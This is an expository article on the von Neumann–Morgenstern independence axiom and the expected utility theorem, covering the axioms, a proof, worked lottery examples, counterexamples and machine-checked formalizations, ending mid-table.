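# The von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom and the expected utility theorem

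## What do the independence axiom and the expected utility theorem say?

The expected utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how people choose, and ought to choose, among options. It applies to choice under risk, where a person knows how probable each possible result is but not which one will happen. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published it in 1944 as part of their theory of games. According to the theorem, if a person's preferences among risky options meet a few conditions, or axioms, then one can assign each possible result a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the option with the higher average utility. The independence axiom is the condition that critics of the theory usually attack. Roughly, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still choose it when a coin toss decides whether you get your choice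 or some third thing.

Averaging utilities is a much older idea than the theorem. Early writers on probability valued a gamble by its expected payoff, the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In 1713 Nicholas Bernoulli devised a game for which this rule gives an implausible answer. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the game pays 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes at toss n. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, yet most people would sell their right to play for a small sum. Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 answered that people average the subjective value of money rather than the money itself. If that value grows as the square root of the payoff, as Cramer proposed, the game is worth a little under $6. Fishburn (1988) points out in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility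 Theory* that Daniel Bernoulli took the averaging for granted. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from assumptions about preference.

### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is anything that might result from a choice, such as a sum of money or a trip to Paris. A lottery, called a "prospect" in older texts, is a list of possible outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. A ticket with a 60% chance of £100 and a 40% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is £40 for certain, which is a single outcome with probability one. We write p(x) for the probability of outcome x in a lottery P.

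Lotteries can themselves be prizes. The mixture αP + (1 − α)R gives lottery P with probability α and lottery R otherwise. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get the ticket just described or nothing. You then hold an even mixture of the ticket and £0, and your chance of winning £100 is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

The theory treats this two-stage lottery as identical to a single 30% chance of £100. In general, it treats the mixture as the single lottery that gives each outcome x the probability αp(x) + (1 − α)r(x). This is called the reduction of compound lotteries. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the reduction also assumes that people don't care how many stages there are, and someone who enjoys or hates the suspense of two draws might care. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, states this assumption explicitly when explaining independence, while Fishburn builds it into the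 definition of a mixture.

### The four axioms

P ≽ Q means that a person considers P at least as good as Q. She strictly prefers P to Q, written P ≻ Q, when P ≽ Q holds and Q ≽ P does not. She is indifferent between them, written P ~ Q, when P ≽ Q and Q ≽ P both hold.

**Completeness.** For any two lotteries P and Q, either P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P, or both.

An investor comparing two portfolios can tell you which she would rather hold, or that she is indifferent. A harder comparison, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is between making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers deny that a rational person must have a view on every such pair. A common fallback, due to Richard Jeffrey, is that she should at least be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms. The theorem needs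 the full completeness axiom, which requires her to prefer one option or be indifferent for every pair.

**Transitivity.** If P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.

Suppose a driver thinks car B is at least as good as car A, and car C is at least as good as B, but she strictly prefers A to C. She owns A. She should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then C plus a little money for A. She now has the car she started with and less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Some philosophers still resist the transitivity axiom because they think speed may matter most when comparing one pair of cars, safety in the next and beauty in the last. John Broome replies that how desirable a fully described car is should not depend on which other car it is compared with.

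**Continuity.** If P ≻ Q and Q ≻ R, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αP + (1 − α)R ≻ Q and Q ≻ βP + (1 − β)R.

Under the continuity axiom, no prize is so good, and no disaster so bad, that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. Someone who really did put survival first, and considered money only when two options were equally safe, could satisfy the other three axioms and still violate continuity. No assignment of utilities would fit her preferences, because death would need a value infinitely far below the rest. Fishburn regards continuity as sensible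 enough, but more a concession to the real number system than a demand of reason.

Machina instead states continuity as the requirement that some mixture of P and R be exactly as good as Q. Fishburn derives this mixture from the version above and the other axioms. The probability that makes the mixture exactly as good as Q makes it possible to measure utility.

**Independence.** For every lottery R and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R.

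Suppose you would rather spend the weekend by the sea than in the hills. You must book today, but a coin toss on Friday will decide whether you have to work instead. If you have to work, the booking makes no difference. If you are free, you would rather be by the sea. So you should book the sea, and it should not matter whether the alternative is work or a wedding, or whether the chance of getting away is a half or a tenth. Machina illustrates the independence axiom with a coin in the same way.

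The restriction to α above 0 is technical, but the axiom fails without it. With α = 0, both mixtures are just R, so they are equally good whatever P and Q are, and nothing follows about how P compares with Q. Parsert, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, a development for the proof checker Isabelle, defines independence with this same range of weights.

### Three versions of independence

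Readers who go from one textbook to another will find different conditions under the same name. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), list three, each for every R and every α strictly between 0 and 1:

- For indifference: if P ~ Q, then αP + (1 − α)R ~ αQ + (1 − α)R. This is the substitution form, since it allows you to replace part of a mixture by something equally good.
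- For weak preference: if P ≽ Q, then αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R.
- For strict preference: if P ≻ Q, then αP + (1 − α)R ≻ αQ + (1 − α)R.

Fishburn and Wakker describe these forms as equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. The "if and only if" axiom stated earlier directly implies all of them. If two lotteries are equally good, each is at least as good as the other, so the same is true of their mixtures with R, which gives the substitution form. If P is strictly better than Q, the mixture of P with R is at least as good as the mixture of Q with R. The two mixtures cannot be equally good, because the "if" half of the axiom would then imply that Q is at least as good as P.

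The proviso about continuity is necessary. A person who is never exactly indifferent between two different lotteries satisfies the substitution form trivially, however erratic her strict preferences are, because she never has an equally good lottery to substitute. Continuity excludes such cases, and versions of the theorem that start from a weaker independence axiom tend to need a stronger continuity axiom. In 1953, I. N. Herstein and John Milnor assumed only the substitution form, and only for 50–50 mixtures, but their continuity axiom was stronger than the one above. N. E. Jensen's 1967 axioms, which Fishburn adopts, combine the strict version with the weaker continuity condition.

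### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, giving a number u(x) to each outcome x, such that for all lotteries P and Q

P ≽ Q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The sum Σ p(x)u(x) is the expected utility of P. Another function v can replace u if and only if v = a + bu for some constants a and b, with b > 0.

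The "if" direction is the easy one. Suppose that expected utilities do rank the lotteries. Any two numbers are comparable, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. Expected utility is also a linear function of the probabilities and therefore a continuous one, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, which takes care of continuity. For independence, write U(P) for the expected utility of P and subtract:

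U(αP + (1 − α)R) − U(αQ + (1 − α)R) = α[U(P) − U(Q)].

The contribution of R has cancelled. Since α is positive, the two mixtures stand in the same order as P and Q.

Deriving the function u from the axioms takes a longer proof, but its correctness is not in doubt. Parsert formalized it in Isabelle, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used the proof checker Lean 4 to verify the existence and uniqueness of u. So anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom or the reduction of compound lotteries.

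### A worked example

Suppose the outcomes are £0, £40 and £100, and a person prefers more money to less. By continuity, there is some chance of £100 (with nothing otherwise) that she finds exactly as good as £40 for sure. Suppose she says this chance is 60%.

Set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. The 60% ticket then has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and since £40 is equally good, u(£40) = 0.6. One question has measured her utility for all the outcomes. Now offer her a choice that she has not yet considered:

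| Lottery | Expected money | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £40, otherwise £0 | £20 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| 25% chance of £100, otherwise £0 | £25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |

If she satisfies the axioms she takes the even chance of £40, although on average it pays £5 less.

One can reach the same answer without using utility. An even chance of £40 is a mixture of £40 and £0. She values £40 the same as the ticket with a 60% chance of £100, so by the substitution form she can replace the £40 with the ticket and be no better or worse off. By reduction, an even chance of a 60% chance of £100 is a 30% chance of £100, which is better than a 25% chance.

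### How far the preferences fix the numbers

The choice of 0 and 1 as the ends of the scale was arbitrary. If we use v = 20 + 50u instead, the utilities become 20, 50 and 70. The even chance of £40 now has expected utility 35 and the 25% chance of £100 has 32.5, so their order is unchanged. Mathematicians call such a change a positive linear transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example. It moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but preserves every comparison between temperature differences.

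Her preferences do fix the ratio of one utility difference to another. The utility gain from £0 to £40 is 1.5 times the gain from £40 to £100 on either scale (0.6 against 0.4, or 30 against 20). This ratio determines which changes in probability she will accept. If some probability is moved from £40 to the two extremes, she needs 1.5 extra percentage points of £100 to compensate her exactly for each extra point of £0, whatever lottery she starts from. Machina draws lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle, where this constant rate makes the lines of equally good lotteries straight and parallel.

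A change to the utilities that preserves only the order of the outcomes can reverse a preference between lotteries. The numbers 0, 0.4 and 1 also rank £100 above £40 above £0, but they give the even chance of £40 an expected utility of 0.20, below the other lottery's 0.25, and so predict the opposite choice. These numbers are proportional to the amounts of money, so they represent someone who ranks lotteries by expected money.

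Machina warns against confusing u, the function on outcomes, with the number attached to a whole lottery. Only u is restricted to linear changes. Cubing every expected utility in the example gives 0.027 and about 0.016, which still rank the two lotteries correctly, although they are no longer averages of the numbers for the outcomes.

### What utility does not mean here

The theorem describes the pattern of a person's preferences and does not imply that she carries out these sums. She may arrive at her preferences by habit or gut feeling. In Machina's formulation, she has a utility function or acts as if she had one. The theorem does not address whether anything in the mind corresponds to the function. In *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Moscati (2023) finds no consensus on this question or several others.

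The function u also does not measure how much pleasure an outcome brings. Economists had long used the word "utility" for psychic satisfaction, and Fishburn reports that the resulting confusion took about a decade to clear up. To measure strength of preference, we could ask the person in the example which sum is halfway between £0 and £100, in the sense that going from nothing to that sum matters to her as much as going from that sum to £100. She might well answer £40, which would put £40 at 0.5 on a scale of felt value, while her choices among lotteries put it at 0.6. The two numbers are consistent, since she may simply dislike risk. But averages of felt value would misdescribe her choices, because the two lotteries in the table would tie at 0.25 and she prefers one of them.

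For similar reasons, the numbers cannot be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who find Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75 for both travellers. Yet the range from Amsterdam to Cardiff may run from living hell to a dream come true for one traveller, and from bad to quite bad for the other.

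## How does independence produce the expected utility formula?

In the worked example with £0, £40 and £100, we fixed the utility of £40 by finding the chance of £100, with nothing otherwise, that is exactly as good as £40. To prove the theorem, we find such a matching chance for every lottery and then show that these chances average as the formula requires. Fishburn (1970) proves a more general version by a similar argument in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*.

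### Every lottery ranks between the best and the worst outcome

There are finitely many outcomes, so by completeness and transitivity there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. (If several tie, we pick one.) We need to show that no lottery is better than b or worse than w. Completeness and transitivity alone don't rule out a gambler who enjoys uncertainty so much that she prefers an even chance of £40 or £100 to £100 for certain, but independence does.

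Suppose that neither P nor Q is better than b. Start with b, which is the same thing as a mixture of b with itself. Replace one part of it by P and then the other part by Q. By independence, neither replacement can improve the mixture:

b = λb + (1 − λ)b ≽ λP + (1 − λ)b ≽ λP + (1 − λ)Q.

By transitivity, the mixture of P and Q is no better than b. We can build any lottery by mixing in its outcomes one at a time, so no lottery is better than b. The same reasoning shows that none is worse than w.

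If b and w are equally good, then so are all lotteries, and we can give every outcome the same utility. From now on, we assume that b ≻ w.

### A higher chance of the best outcome is better

Let T(α) be the ticket αb + (1 − α)w, which gives the best outcome b with probability α and the worst outcome w otherwise. We want to show that T(α) ≻ T(β) whenever α > β.

If b ≻ w, any ticket that gives b with positive probability α and w otherwise is better than w. By independence, mixing both sides of b ≻ w with w gives αb + (1 − α)w ≻ αw + (1 − α)w, and the right-hand side is w.

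The ticket with the lower chance is itself a mixture of the other ticket and w:

T(β) = (β/α)T(α) + (1 − β/α)w.

The probability of b on the right is (β/α) × α = β. For instance, a 30% chance of £100 is the same as a 50% chance of getting a 60% chance of £100. So T(β) is T(α) with part of it replaced by w. Since w is worse than T(α), independence implies that T(β) is too.

### Each lottery has exactly one matching chance

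A lottery P has matching chance 1 if it is as good as b and 0 if it is as good as w. Otherwise, b ≻ P ≻ w.

By completeness, each ticket is better than P, worse than P or equally good. If one ticket is better than P, then by transitivity so is every ticket with a higher chance of b. So there is a cut-off α* such that every ticket with a chance above α* is better than P and no ticket with a chance below it is. Continuity implies that the ticket with chance α* is exactly as good as P.

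- Suppose T(α*) ≻ P. Since P ≻ w, continuity implies that some mixture of T(α*) and w is still better than P. But that mixture is a ticket with a chance below α*, and no such ticket is better than P.
- Suppose P ≻ T(α*). Since b ≻ P, continuity implies that some mixture of b and T(α*) is still worse than P. But that mixture is a ticket with a chance above α*, and all of those are better than P.

By completeness, the only remaining possibility is T(α*) ~ P. No other chance of b gives a ticket exactly as good as P, because a ticket with a higher chance of b is always better than one with a lower chance.

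Let U(P) be the matching chance of P. Every lottery is as good as its ticket, and tickets with higher chances are better, so P ≽ Q if and only if U(P) ≥ U(Q). So U represents her preferences. We haven't yet shown that it is an expected utility, because we don't know how U(P) depends on the values U assigns to P's outcomes.

### The matching chances average

Take a mixture of any two lotteries, λP + (1 − λ)Q. Use the substitution form of independence to replace P by its ticket, and then again to replace Q by its ticket:

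λP + (1 − λ)Q ~ λT(U(P)) + (1 − λ)Q ~ λT(U(P)) + (1 − λ)T(U(Q)).

The last lottery has two stages, but it can only end in b or w. By reduction, it is a single ticket whose chance of b is λU(P) + (1 − λ)U(Q). Since each lottery has only one matching chance,

U(λP + (1 − λ)Q) = λU(P) + (1 − λ)U(Q).

Now let u(x) be the matching chance of getting outcome x for certain. A lottery with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ gives x₁ with probability p₁, and otherwise gives a smaller lottery over x₂ and x₃ with probabilities p₂/(1 − p₁) and p₃/(1 − p₁). Applying the equation twice, we get

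U(P) = p₁u(x₁) + (1 − p₁)[p₂u(x₂) + p₃u(x₃)]/(1 − p₁) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + p₃u(x₃).

With more outcomes, we repeat the step until none are left. That is the expected utility formula.

Suppose a person finds £40 as good as a 60% chance of £100, and she has a lottery with a 20% chance of £100, a 50% chance of £40 and a 30% chance of nothing. By independence, replacing the £40 with a 60% chance of £100 leaves the lottery equally good. This adds 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points, to her chance of £100, bringing it to 50%. The formula gives the same number. With utilities of 1 for £100, 0.6 for £40 and 0 for nothing, the expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. On this scale, an expected utility of 0.5 means that the lottery is as good as a 50% chance of the best prize.

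It remains to show that u is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Suppose that the expected value of another function v also represents her preferences. She finds x exactly as good as the ticket T(u(x)), so both must have the same expected v:

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + [1 − u(x)]v(w) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)]u(x).

The bracketed term multiplying u(x) is positive because she prefers b to w, so v is a positive linear transformation of u. Conversely, as we saw earlier, any such transformation preserves the order of the expected utilities.

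### The converse, in a triangle

We have already seen algebraically that expected utility implies independence, because the contribution of the common part R cancels. The economist Jacob Marschak (1951), in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, gave a geometric proof. ("Moral expectation" is an old name for expected utility.)

With three outcomes, two probabilities are enough to describe a lottery, so we can draw each lottery as a point. The horizontal coordinate is the probability of £0, and the vertical coordinate is the probability of £100. The remaining probability is the chance of £40. The possible points fill a triangle with £40 for certain at the origin, £0 for certain at the right-hand corner and £100 for certain at the top.

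If h is the probability of £0 and k the probability of £100, the expected utility in our example is

k + 0.6(1 − h − k) = 0.6 − 0.6h + 0.4k.

All lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line with slope 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The slope is the same at every level of expected utility, so the indifference classes are parallel line segments, with preference increasing towards the upper left.

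The substitution form, which Marschak calls Postulate IV, now follows from school geometry. Let P and Q be two points on one indifference line, and let R be any third point. Mixing each of them with R in the same proportion moves both the same fraction of the way towards R. By similar triangles, the segment between the two new points is parallel to the segment between P and Q. Since indifference lines are parallel, the one through the first new point also passes through the second, so the two mixtures are equally good.

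For example, £40 for certain is the point (0, 0), and the equally good 60% ticket is (0.4, 0.6). Mixing each half and half with £0, which is the point (1, 0), gives (0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). The segment joining these new points is half as long as the original, but its slope is still 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

Marschak's proof covers any finite number of outcomes. With four outcomes, the lotteries fill a tetrahedron and the indifference classes are parallel slices through it. With more, the classes are parallel hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes. Betweenness, a weaker condition than independence, is enough with continuity to make the indifference lines straight, but only independence makes them parallel.

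### What goes wrong without each axiom

**Without independence.** Suppose a person values a lottery over sums of money at its mean minus 0.005 times its variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. This is a simple way to penalise risk. Her preferences are complete and transitive, since she ranks lotteries by a number, and they satisfy continuity because the mean and the variance change smoothly with the probabilities. But consider these four lotteries:

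| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of £0 or £100 | 50 | 2,500 | 37.5 |
| £35 for certain | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Half chance of that gamble, otherwise £0 | 25 | 1,875 | 15.63 |
| Half chance of £35, otherwise £0 | 17.5 | 306.25 | 15.97 |

She prefers the gamble to £35, but prefers a half chance of £35 to a half chance of the gamble. No utility function can produce this pair of choices.

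For her, the proof fails at the step that averages matching chances. She still prefers higher chances of £100, and each lottery over £0, £35 and £100 still has one matching chance of £100. For £35 it is about 47.5%. If matching chances averaged, a half chance of £35 would match a 23.7% chance of £100, but by her formula it matches about 25.5%. Her preferences still have a numerical representation, but it is not an average. As Fishburn puts it, without independence, the "expectation" part of expected utility vanishes.

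Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon*, show that if preferences approximately satisfy independence, they have a representation close to expected utility, and how close depends on the size of the violation.

The person who puts survival first violates only continuity if she uses expected money just to break ties. Her preferences satisfy independence because, if P carries a smaller chance of death than Q, the mixture of P with R carries a smaller chance than the mixture of Q with R in the same proportion. If the chances are equal, they stay equal, and the mixtures rank the same way on expected money as P and Q do.

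She has no matching chance. Fishburn describes a choice between $1 for certain and a gamble in which you toss a coin n times, are executed if it lands heads every time, and otherwise receive $2. With a hundred tosses, only one of about 10³⁰ possible sequences is fatal. She still takes the $1, and would do so for any n. The only "ticket" she prefers to $1 is $2 with no risk at all, so no probability of winning the $2 makes her indifferent between the ticket and the $1.

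Even here, she can still score every lottery by two expected values. The first counts death as −1 and everything else as 0, and the second counts money. She uses the second only if the first is tied. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other axioms, with both the strict and the substitution forms of independence, have a representation of this kind, although the list of expected values may be infinitely long. Adding continuity reduces the list to a single expected value.

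Suppose a person's preferences are incomplete because she is unsure how much £40 matters to her. She considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to £0 and 1 to £100, but one assigns 0.5 to £40 and the other assigns 0.7. She prefers one lottery to another only when it has higher expected utility under both functions. She prefers £40 to a 40% chance of £100, and an 80% chance of £100 to £40, but she doesn't rank £40 against a 60% chance of £100.

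Her preferences satisfy transitivity and independence because the ranking given by each utility function does. But assigning a single number to each lottery can't represent them, since any two numbers can be compared and she can't compare some of the lotteries. Marschak assumes completeness partly for this reason. She could complete her preferences consistently by choosing a utility for £40 between 0.5 and 0.7, but her existing preferences don't determine which one.

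Independence can fill some gaps by itself. In an example of Fishburn's, a person cannot decide between two complicated lotteries:

- a 10% chance of $50, a 45% chance of $80 and a 45% chance of $100
- a 2% chance of $0, a 45% chance of $80 and a 53% chance of $100.

Both lotteries give a 90% chance of an even gamble between $80 and $100. In the remaining 10% of cases, the first gives $50 for certain and the second gives an 80% chance of $100. If someone prefers the 80% chance of $100 to the $50, independence implies that they should choose the second lottery.

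Fishburn also doubts that indifference is always transitive. You surely prefer $36 to $35, but you might be unable to rank either sum against an even chance of $0 or $100, and so count yourself indifferent in both cases. Both sums then have a matching chance of 50%, which doesn't reflect your preference for $36.

### Weaker assumptions

The proof above uses the strict form of independence in some places and the substitution form in others. Jensen showed that it is enough to assume the strict form, because the substitution form follows from it with the help of the other axioms. Fishburn reproduces the argument. Suppose that P and Q are equally good and both better than R, but that αP + (1 − α)R is worse than αQ + (1 − α)R. Then we can dilute the better mixture with more R until it is exactly as good as the worse one. The result has the form

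α[βQ + (1 − β)R] + (1 − α)R, with β strictly between 0 and 1.

But the lottery in square brackets is Q mixed with something worse, so it is worse than Q and therefore worse than P. By the strict form of independence, the whole mixture must then be worse than αP + (1 − α)R. The mixture cannot be both worse than this lottery and exactly as good, so the supposition was false. A similar argument works if R is better than P and Q.

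This derivation needs the right continuity axiom. Marschak required only that if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. This requirement and the substitution form still allow a person who thinks that £100 for certain is best, £0 for certain is worst and all genuine gambles between them are equally good. She satisfies the substitution form because mixing two gambles with anything only yields more gambles. But she has no expected utility function, because she doesn't care whether her chance of £100 is 1% or 99%. Marschak excluded her with an extra postulate that at least two lotteries which give every outcome some chance are not equally good. The strict form of independence also excludes her, because it implies that a higher chance of £100 is better.

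In 1953 Herstein and Milnor proved the theorem without assuming that there are only finitely many outcomes. They also dropped earlier assumptions about the topology of the set of lotteries, that is, about which lotteries count as close to one another. Their theorem applies to any mixture set, their term for a collection of objects with a mixing operation that obeys three rules.

- Mixing P and Q with all the weight on P gives P.
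- The order in which we write the two parts doesn't matter.
- Mixing in stages is the same as mixing once with the multiplied weights: α[βP + (1 − β)Q] + (1 − α)Q = αβP + (1 − αβ)Q.

The last rule is a form of reduction. If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one to fix the scale. Fishburn therefore chooses two lotteries that are not equally good, measures the lotteries ranked between them, and then extends the scale to lotteries outside that range. O’Callaghan (2016), in *Measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges*, obtains the same kind of utility function even when some pairs of objects cannot be mixed.

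### Machine-checked proofs

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, verified both directions of the theorem in Isabelle. They follow nearly the same route as the proof above and introduce each assumption only when they need it. This makes it easy to see that the preference for higher chances of the better prize depends on completeness, transitivity and independence, but not on continuity or a finite number of outcomes. They also had to prove separately that one may substitute an equally good lottery in the second part of a mixture as well as the first, a step they had never seen mentioned in the literature.

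The continuity axiom in Li's Lean version conflicts with independence. It applies whenever P ≽ Q ≽ R and P ≻ R, so Q can be P itself. The axiom then requires some mixture of P and R to be strictly better than P, but independence requires every such mixture to be worse than P, because P is better than R. Nobody who strictly prefers one lottery to another can satisfy both axioms, so Li's existence theorem covers only people who are indifferent between all lotteries. Restricting the continuity axiom to cases where P ≻ Q and Q ≻ R removes the contradiction. The Isabelle proof avoids the problem because its continuity axiom requires only a mixture that is exactly as good as Q.

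More recently, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, used Lean to study a neighbouring theorem about when the utility of a bundle with several components is the sum of a utility for each component. Their central result is that one structural condition used in the proof does not follow from the more basic axioms about how a person orders the bundles, so their version of the theorem assumes that condition.

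## Where is independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern do not list independence among their axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theorem is still correct because they built that assumption into the objects the axioms describe.

The first edition, in 1944, listed the axioms without a full proof of the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern promised to publish the proof in a journal, but then found it more convenient to add it as an appendix to the second edition, in 1947. The third edition, in 1953, has a new preface and fewer misprints, but its list of axioms still does not include the independence axiom.

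### The list

Von Neumann and Morgenstern state their axioms for a collection of things u, v, w and so on, which they call "utilities". One can be preferable to another, written u > v, and any two can be mixed, written αu + (1 − α)v, with α strictly between 0 and 1. To explain mixing, they imagine someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. He can choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that will contain tea or milk, each with a 50% chance. If he takes the coffee, they infer that he prefers coffee to milk by more than he prefers tea to coffee.

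| Label | Axiom | The authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3:A:a | Exactly one of u = v, u > v and u < v holds. | Preferences are complete, as economists who use indifference curves already assume. |
| 3:A:b | If u > v and v > w, then u > w. | Preference is transitive. |
| 3:B:a | If u < v, then u < αu + (1 − α)v. | If v is better than u, then even a chance of v, with u otherwise, is better than u. |
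| 3:B:b | If u > v, then u > αu + (1 − α)v. | The same, with "worse" for "better". |
| 3:B:c | If u < w < v, then αu + (1 − α)v < w for some α. | However good v is, a small enough chance of it leaves the mixture below w. |
| 3:B:d | If u > w > v, then αu + (1 − α)v > w for some α. | However bad v is, a small enough chance of it leaves the mixture above w. |
| 3:C:a | αu + (1 − α)v = (1 − α)v + αu | The order of the parts is irrelevant. |
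| 3:C:b | α(βu + (1 − β)v) + (1 − α)v = αβu + (1 − αβ)v | Mixing in two steps is the same as mixing in one. |

The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, 3:B:c and 3:B:d are continuity, and 3:C:b is a form of reduction. None of the axioms compares two mixtures that share a third ingredient, as independence does. Axioms 3:B:a and 3:B:b compare a mixture with one of its own ingredients. The continuity axioms involve three utilities, but they compare a mixture of two of them with the third, w, which is never mixed with anything.

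Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted each axiom to have an immediate intuitive meaning, so that readers could judge directly whether it was appropriate. Independence was not one of the axioms, so readers could not judge it this way.

### Equally good lotteries are the same object

Because 3:A:a uses an equals sign, its letters u and v must stand for something that equally good lotteries have in common. The person who finds £40 for certain exactly as good as a 60% chance of £100 prefers neither lottery to the other, yet the two lotteries are different. If u and v stood for the lotteries, none of the three relations would hold between them, and 3:A:a would be false. Fishburn and Wakker interpret each "utility" as an indifference class, the set of all lotteries that a person finds exactly as good as a given one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remark in a footnote that points on the same indifference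 curve "must be identified".

Suppose we mix the class containing £40 with the class containing £0, half and half. If we pick £40 from the first class, we get an even chance of £40, and if we pick the 60% ticket from it instead, we get a 30% chance of £100. The expression ½u + ½v is supposed to denote a single utility, so these two lotteries have to be equally good. This requirement is the substitution form of independence, so anyone who writes ½u + ½v for indifference classes has already assumed it.

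Von Neumann and Morgenstern take this step in a single sentence. They assume that people can combine imagined events with probabilities, and write that "therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". This does not follow, because a person may be able to imagine any mixture of events and still find that replacing one event with an equally good one makes the mixture better or worse.

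Given the substitution form, the listed axioms also imply the strict form of independence. Suppose that u > v and that we mix each with w in the same proportion.

- If w ranks between u and v, then by 3:B the mixture of u and w is better than w, and the mixture of v and w is worse than w.
- If w ranks below both, continuity gives some β for which v = βu + (1 − β)w. By 3:C:b, αv + (1 − α)w is then αβu + (1 − αβ)w. This contains less of u than αu + (1 − α)w does, so it is worse.
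- If w ranks above both, the same argument works upside down.

Ties between w and one of the others are just as easy. The second case depends on the hidden assumption. For lotteries, continuity shows only that v is as good as some mixture of u and w. To replace v with that mixture inside a larger mixture, we need the substitution form.

### Masses and preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern justify their procedure by comparing it with physics, where certain quantities have what they call "natural" operations. For example, one can add two masses or take the centre of gravity of two positions. They treat αu + (1 − α)v as the centre of gravity of u and v, with weights α and 1 − α.

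Fishburn and Wakker explain what such a comparison requires. We can add masses, and not just put objects together, because the combined mass of A and B stays the same when we replace A with another object of equal mass. Experience has put this beyond dispute, but it isn't logically necessary. Volume lacks this property. Half a litre of water added to half a litre of water makes a litre, but if we replace one of the halves with the same volume of alcohol, the result is slightly less than a litre.

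For preferences, the corresponding question is whether people treat equally good lotteries as interchangeable inside a mixture, and the evidence has not settled this in the axiom's favour. Fishburn and Wakker give a version of an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, who reported that most people prefer $100 million for certain to a 98% chance of $500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of $500 million to a 1% chance of $100 million. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 99% chance of nothing produces the second pair, so these choices violate the strict form of independence. One can still argue, as Marschak and Samuelson did, that reasonable people *ought* to treat equally good lotteries as interchangeable, but the analogy with mass does not support that claim.

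Von Neumann and Morgenstern found completeness much more questionable than mixing. They conceded that a person might not always be able to say which of two things she prefers, but they thought that anyone who can imagine two situations can also imagine having a chance of each. The second point is a good defence of mixing situations, but it does not show that one can mix their utilities.

### Applied to lotteries, the axioms give only betweenness

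Suppose instead that u and v stand for lotteries and that the equals sign in 3:A:a means indifference. Then 3:B:a and 3:B:b together require a mixture of two unequally good lotteries to rank strictly between them, a condition called betweenness. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician L. J. Savage claimed that conditions of this kind were enough for expected utility. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Samuelson persuaded Savage in letters of 1950 that they were not, and Savage acknowledged the correction in print the next year.

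A person can satisfy every axiom on the list, read in this way, and still violate independence. Suppose there are three outcomes, worst, middle and best, with utilities u of 0, 0.5 and 1. Each outcome also has a weight w, which is 1 for the worst, 2 for the middle and 1 for the best. She ranks lotteries by the score

V(P) = Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

If all the weights were equal, they would cancel and V would be expected utility. Here the middle outcome counts double.

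Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity for the same reasons as those of the person who penalised variance, and 3:C because only the final probabilities enter the formula. For betweenness, write W(P) for the denominator Σ p(x)w(x). Then

V(αP + (1 − α)Q) = [αW(P)V(P) + (1 − α)W(Q)V(Q)] / [αW(P) + (1 − α)W(Q)].

This is an average of V(P) and V(Q) with positive weights, so it lies strictly between them whenever they differ. But look at what happens when we mix two equally good lotteries with the worst outcome:

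| Lottery | Score | Score when mixed half and half with the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 |
| Even chance of best or worst | 0.5 | 0.25/1 = 0.25 |

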